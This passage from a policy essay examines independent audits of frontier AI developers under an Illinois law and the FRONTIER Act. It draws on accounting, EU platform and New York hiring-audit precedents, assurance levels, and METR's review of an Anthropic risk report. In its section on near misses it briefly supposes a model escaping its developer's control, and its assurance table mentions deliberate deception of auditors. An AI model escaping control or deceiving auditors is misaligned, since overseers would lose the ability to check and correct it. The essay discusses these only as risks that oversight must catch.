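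A milder rule would exclude a firm only from auditing developers whose products it sells. PwC could then not audit OpenAI, but it could audit Anthropic if it had no sales agreement with Anthropic. A firm that already audits a developer's accounts might be a good candidate, because the SEC restricts its other business with that developer.

The specialists are free of most of these sales deals but could not do all the work. If each person costs $300,000 a year, a $5 million audit pays for about 17 people, and ten audits would need about 170. METR and Vals AI are both much smaller than that and already have other work. METR also refuses fees, and Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, has only about 30 employees, according to CNBC (2026).

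These groups could grow quickly. Vals AI had eight employees at the start of 2026 and raised $40 million in August. But an audit also needs many kinds of expertise. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues that mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias, physical safety and the incentives inside the company.

Developers will probably find enough auditors to comply with the Illinois law by January 2028, because the law mostly concerns governance and does not clearly exclude firms that sell a developer's products. If it did exclude them, perhaps two to five organizations could lead an audit, and several of those would need partners, though this is a guess because nobody has yet done one of these audits. Two to five would be too few for competition or random assignment to work well. The shortage would be worse if developers also insisted that an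 auditor work for only one of them at a time, because ten developers would then need ten auditors.

### What would widen the field

The quickest way to get more auditors is to let organizations share the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so that no organization has to employ every kind of expert. For example, a mid-sized accounting firm could check a developer's governance while a specialist tested its safeguards. As in a French joint audit, smaller organizations would gain experience without auditing a whole company alone. The law would need to make one organization responsible for the final report. Otherwise, each could blame the other for anything the audit missed.

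Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors, with separate endorsements for each specialty. In 2008, people in the audit industry doubted that accreditation would help smaller accounting firms much, because large companies already trusted the Big Four. Accreditation might help more in AI, where few auditors have an established reputation.

Lawmakers could make large firms choose between auditing a developer and selling its products, but most would probably choose sales. The whole Illinois audit market might be worth less than a single partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. Developers could instead keep at least one large firm free of sales agreements, as some companies do with the Big Four. They would have to start well before 2028, since a firm may need time to end a contract and train its staff.

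More money would help specialists hire. Outside investors have helped Britain's mid-sized accounting firms win larger clients, but an investor in an AI auditor might also own shares in the developers it audits. Disclosing the auditor's owners would at least reveal that conflict. Governments could also buy audits of the AI systems they use, which would give specialists income from outside the small group of frontier developers.

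A public auditor, like the one planned for English councils, could audit developers when no independent private firm was able to. It would also make bad private firms easier to punish, because their clients could switch to the public auditor. When Andersen was indicted in 2002, the SEC gave the firm's clients more time to file audited accounts. Illinois could prepare a similar extension for developers whose auditor closed or lost its right to practise.

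## What an auditor can certify when standards are unsettled

Developers will probably be able to find an auditor by January 2028, but the auditor will have few agreed standards to apply. An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer follows the developer's own framework, rather than detailed outside rules like those for company accounts. This lack of outside standards may be the strongest objection to using financial auditing as a precedent, because the value of an auditor's report is limited by the standard the auditor applies.

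### Three opinions an AI auditor could give

A law could ask an AI auditor for any of three opinions, and each needs a different standard.

| | Compliance opinion | Controls opinion | Risk opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the auditor concludes** | The developer followed its own framework | The developer's safety controls work | The model's risk is acceptable |
| **Standard needed** | The framework | A definition of a control that works | A limit on acceptable risk |
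| **Illinois law** | Yes | A "detailed assessment", but no verdict | No |
| **FRONTIER Act, large developers** | Yes | The same as Illinois | No |
| **FRONTIER Act, very large developers** | Yes | Yes, from a licensed IVO | Yes, from a licensed IVO |

The law firm Cooley tells its clients that AI audits involve evaluating judgements about model safety and catastrophic risk. That description fits the risk opinion better than the audit Illinois requires.

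The compliance opinion is the easiest to give, and a developer can make it easier by promising little. Suppose one developer promises to start testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release, and another promises only "appropriate" tests. Both start testing a week before release. The auditor must report a deviation at the first developer but may find none at the second, even though both did the same work. Cooley warns that regulators could use audit findings as evidence against a developer, which gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague. The FRONTIER Act would limit this vagueness by giving the government 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which it would then review every year.

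Accountants' own standards offer some protection against vague criteria. Before accountants give an opinion on something other than financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions, they must check that the criteria are suitable. The company may write the criteria itself, but American standards require them to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant could therefore refuse to give an opinion on a framework that committed the developer only to "appropriate" tests. It is unclear whether this duty applies to the Illinois audit, and it may not bind an auditor who is not an accountant.

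The risk opinion, in which an IVO would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, is much harder. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected cost of the catastrophe only if its probability is below 2%. An IVO that estimated the probability at 1% would approve the model, and one that estimated it at 4% would not. Neither could prove the other wrong, because nobody has seen enough such catastrophes to know how often they happen.

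Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods instead of following a common one. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting the licence, and revoke it if new technology made those methods obsolete. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because it would let methods change along with the models instead of fixing technical standards in law. But two IVOs could judge the same model by different methods, and a developer could hire the one whose method suited it.

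### Accounting rules came after auditors

Financial auditors also started without settled rules. In 1844 the British Parliament required many companies to present a "full and fair" balance sheet and have auditors examine it, but did not specify how to value the items on it. Parliament dropped the audit requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900.

In the early 1930s, American companies could largely choose their own accounting methods. Between 1932 and 1934, the accountants' professional institute and the New York Stock Exchange discussed how to make company accounts more reliable. The accountants advised against a single set of rules. They proposed that each listed company choose its methods within broad limits, disclose them and apply them consistently. Auditors would then report on whether the accounts followed accepted principles. The Illinois audit is closer to this proposal than to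 a modern financial audit.

Common auditing rules developed slowly, and some came only after a scandal. In 1938 investigators discovered that managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had faked about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. The company's auditor had not attended the inventory counts or written to the customers, because the profession did not yet require either. Accountants made both standard practice in 1939.

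| Date | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1933–34 | Congress requires audited accounts from public companies and creates the SEC, with power over accounting rules |
| 1939 | A committee of accountants starts to issue bulletins on accounting methods |
| 1948 | The accountants' institute adopts general auditing standards |
| 1973 | The independent Financial Accounting Standards Board takes over writing accounting rules |
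| 1992 | A private committee publishes the framework that most companies now use to judge internal controls |
| 2003 | The PCAOB starts to set auditing standards for public companies |

This history weakens the objection that audits must wait for settled standards. Auditors helped to develop the standards, partly because their failures showed which rules were missing. But even in the 1930s, the SEC could reject a company's accounting methods if they lacked authoritative support. The Illinois law gives no official a comparable power to reject a weak framework. It also took almost 40 years after the first federal audit requirement to create an independent board for accounting rules, and AI developers may build far more dangerous models in much less time.

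### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union already requires audits against vaguely worded duties. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year.

The platform chooses its auditor, but the independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

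The Big Four did much of the auditing in the first round. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists EY's audit reports on Facebook, YouTube, Google Search, Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform could get the same overall opinion for one breach as for twenty, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that if the opinion is not positive, the platform has to act on the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.

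*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It compared how the auditors had checked duties concerning recommender systems (the software that decides what each user sees), advertising based on sensitive personal data, and advertising aimed at children by profiling them. It found that the auditors had used inconsistent methods and that some of their checks lacked technical depth.

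The inconsistency came partly from the law. The DSA requires platforms to explain, in "plain and intelligible language", the "most significant" criteria their recommender systems use, but it defines neither phrase, so platforms and auditors came up with their own interpretations and benchmarks. The European Commission's rules for the audits require little more than that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. The platforms therefore helped set the standard for their own audits, as developers will in Illinois.

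The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts. They could use familiar methods, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see if it worked. These methods can show that a control existed and worked on the day of the check, but they are less useful for software that keeps changing and treats each user differently.

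What software reports about itself can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite research that found TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed that these were false.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users, such as a child's account, and record what the platform shows them. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be the auditor running its own evaluations, which the Illinois audit provision does not require. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ from one another and keep changing.

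Every platform in the European system has the same duties, so outsiders can see when two auditors treat one duty differently. Illinois reports will be harder to compare because each developer will have its own framework.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies exactly what auditors must calculate but sets no passing result. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of it. The employer or the company that sells the tool pays for the audit.

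The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not stop an employer from using a tool with a lower ratio. The auditor can therefore do the calculation correctly without concluding that the tool is fair.

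*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, employers and the companies selling the tools had to settle those questions in practice, and the researchers concluded that the result did not protect job applicants.

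The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem by using revenue and computing power to decide which developers need an audit, so a developer cannot escape one by arguing that its model plays only a small part in a decision. But Illinois leaves "substantially complied" undefined, so auditors and developers will have to agree on what it means, at least until a court or the attorney general intervenes.

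### AI Assurance Levels

The Illinois law also does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and set out what evidence each level requires and what the auditor could still miss. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
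| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months; tests of one system and limited internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
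| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and relevant records | The developer carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

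"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It projects that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon after publication.

Under this proposal, AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. An audit that the developer pays for could therefore never exceed AAL-2, however much access the auditor had. An audit under the Illinois law might not reach even AAL-2, which includes staff interviews, because the law does not expressly mention interviews.

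The levels measure how strong the evidence is, not how safe the model is. An auditor could have very strong evidence that a developer's safeguards were poor. Stating the level would make opinions on compliance and controls easier to interpret, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An auditor can give a useful opinion without a settled standard if it explains its reasoning. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that refuses fees, did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

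METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR thought had too few participants, poorly framed questions and too narrow a choice of answers. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

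METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the evaluations, since a developer might not announce such a result.

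A pass or fail verdict would have hidden this disagreement. When a financial auditor finds a company's figure right but its method poor, it may give a clean opinion and raise the problem privately with the audit committee. METR published its criticisms and an updated review that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had changed.

The opinion covered only one section of the report and no model more capable than Opus 4.6. METR's summary did not quantify "very low", so another evaluator might have used the same words for a different level of risk. By November, METR had found that AI was considerably speeding up Anthropic's own research, the possibility METR had criticised the February report for overlooking.

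### Models that change before the next audit

A yearly audit of an AI developer could go out of date within months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about three would come out between yearly audits.

Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because users discover new ways around its safeguards and developers replace the model. They expect findings about security and monitoring systems to last longer, and findings about governance to last longest. They were writing about internal audit, but outside auditors have the same problem. The Illinois audit mostly concerns governance, so many of its findings could hold for a year, but governance findings are the least informative about what a model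 can do.

A model can become riskier without being retrained. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might give it a new tool, loosen a filter or change which requests go to which model. An auditor could also approve the main product and miss a less protected model that only the developer's staff use.

The Illinois law does not require a new audit when a developer releases a new model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model. It would also require an IVO that decided its earlier approval was no longer valid to report this to the government and the developer within seven days. Similarly, a US listed company that finds its published accounts are unreliable must announce this within four business days.

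Standards for auditors can go out of date as well. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. A standard written for the original version would not have covered the risks these changes added. Publishing a standard test can also make it less useful, because its questions may end up in a model's training data. The paper calls for a permanent board to keep revising the standards, and cites financial accounting as one precedent. Such a board would need to revise standards much faster than accountants did in the 20th century.

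### A catastrophe cannot be restated

When a financial auditor misses an error, the company can restate its accounts and investors may recover some of their money, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe that kills 50 people. An AI auditor should therefore be more reluctant than a financial auditor to give a favourable opinion on weak evidence, even though withholding one could delay a safe model.

AI catastrophes may also be too rare to show which auditors do good work. If each of ten developers had a 2% chance each year of causing one, there would be about a 36% chance of none in five years, so five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the auditors had been right.

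Near misses could provide better evidence. For example, if a model escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone, an inspector could check whether the auditor had examined the safeguard that failed. But in the Illinois General Assembly's text, a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would give inspectors many more cases to learn from.

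An auditor also needs a way to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Financial auditors can disclaim an opinion, and the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe anything that limited its assessment. The Illinois law does not say what an auditor should do if the developer withholds evidence. An auditor that wants to keep the client could report "substantial compliance" based on the records it was allowed to see.
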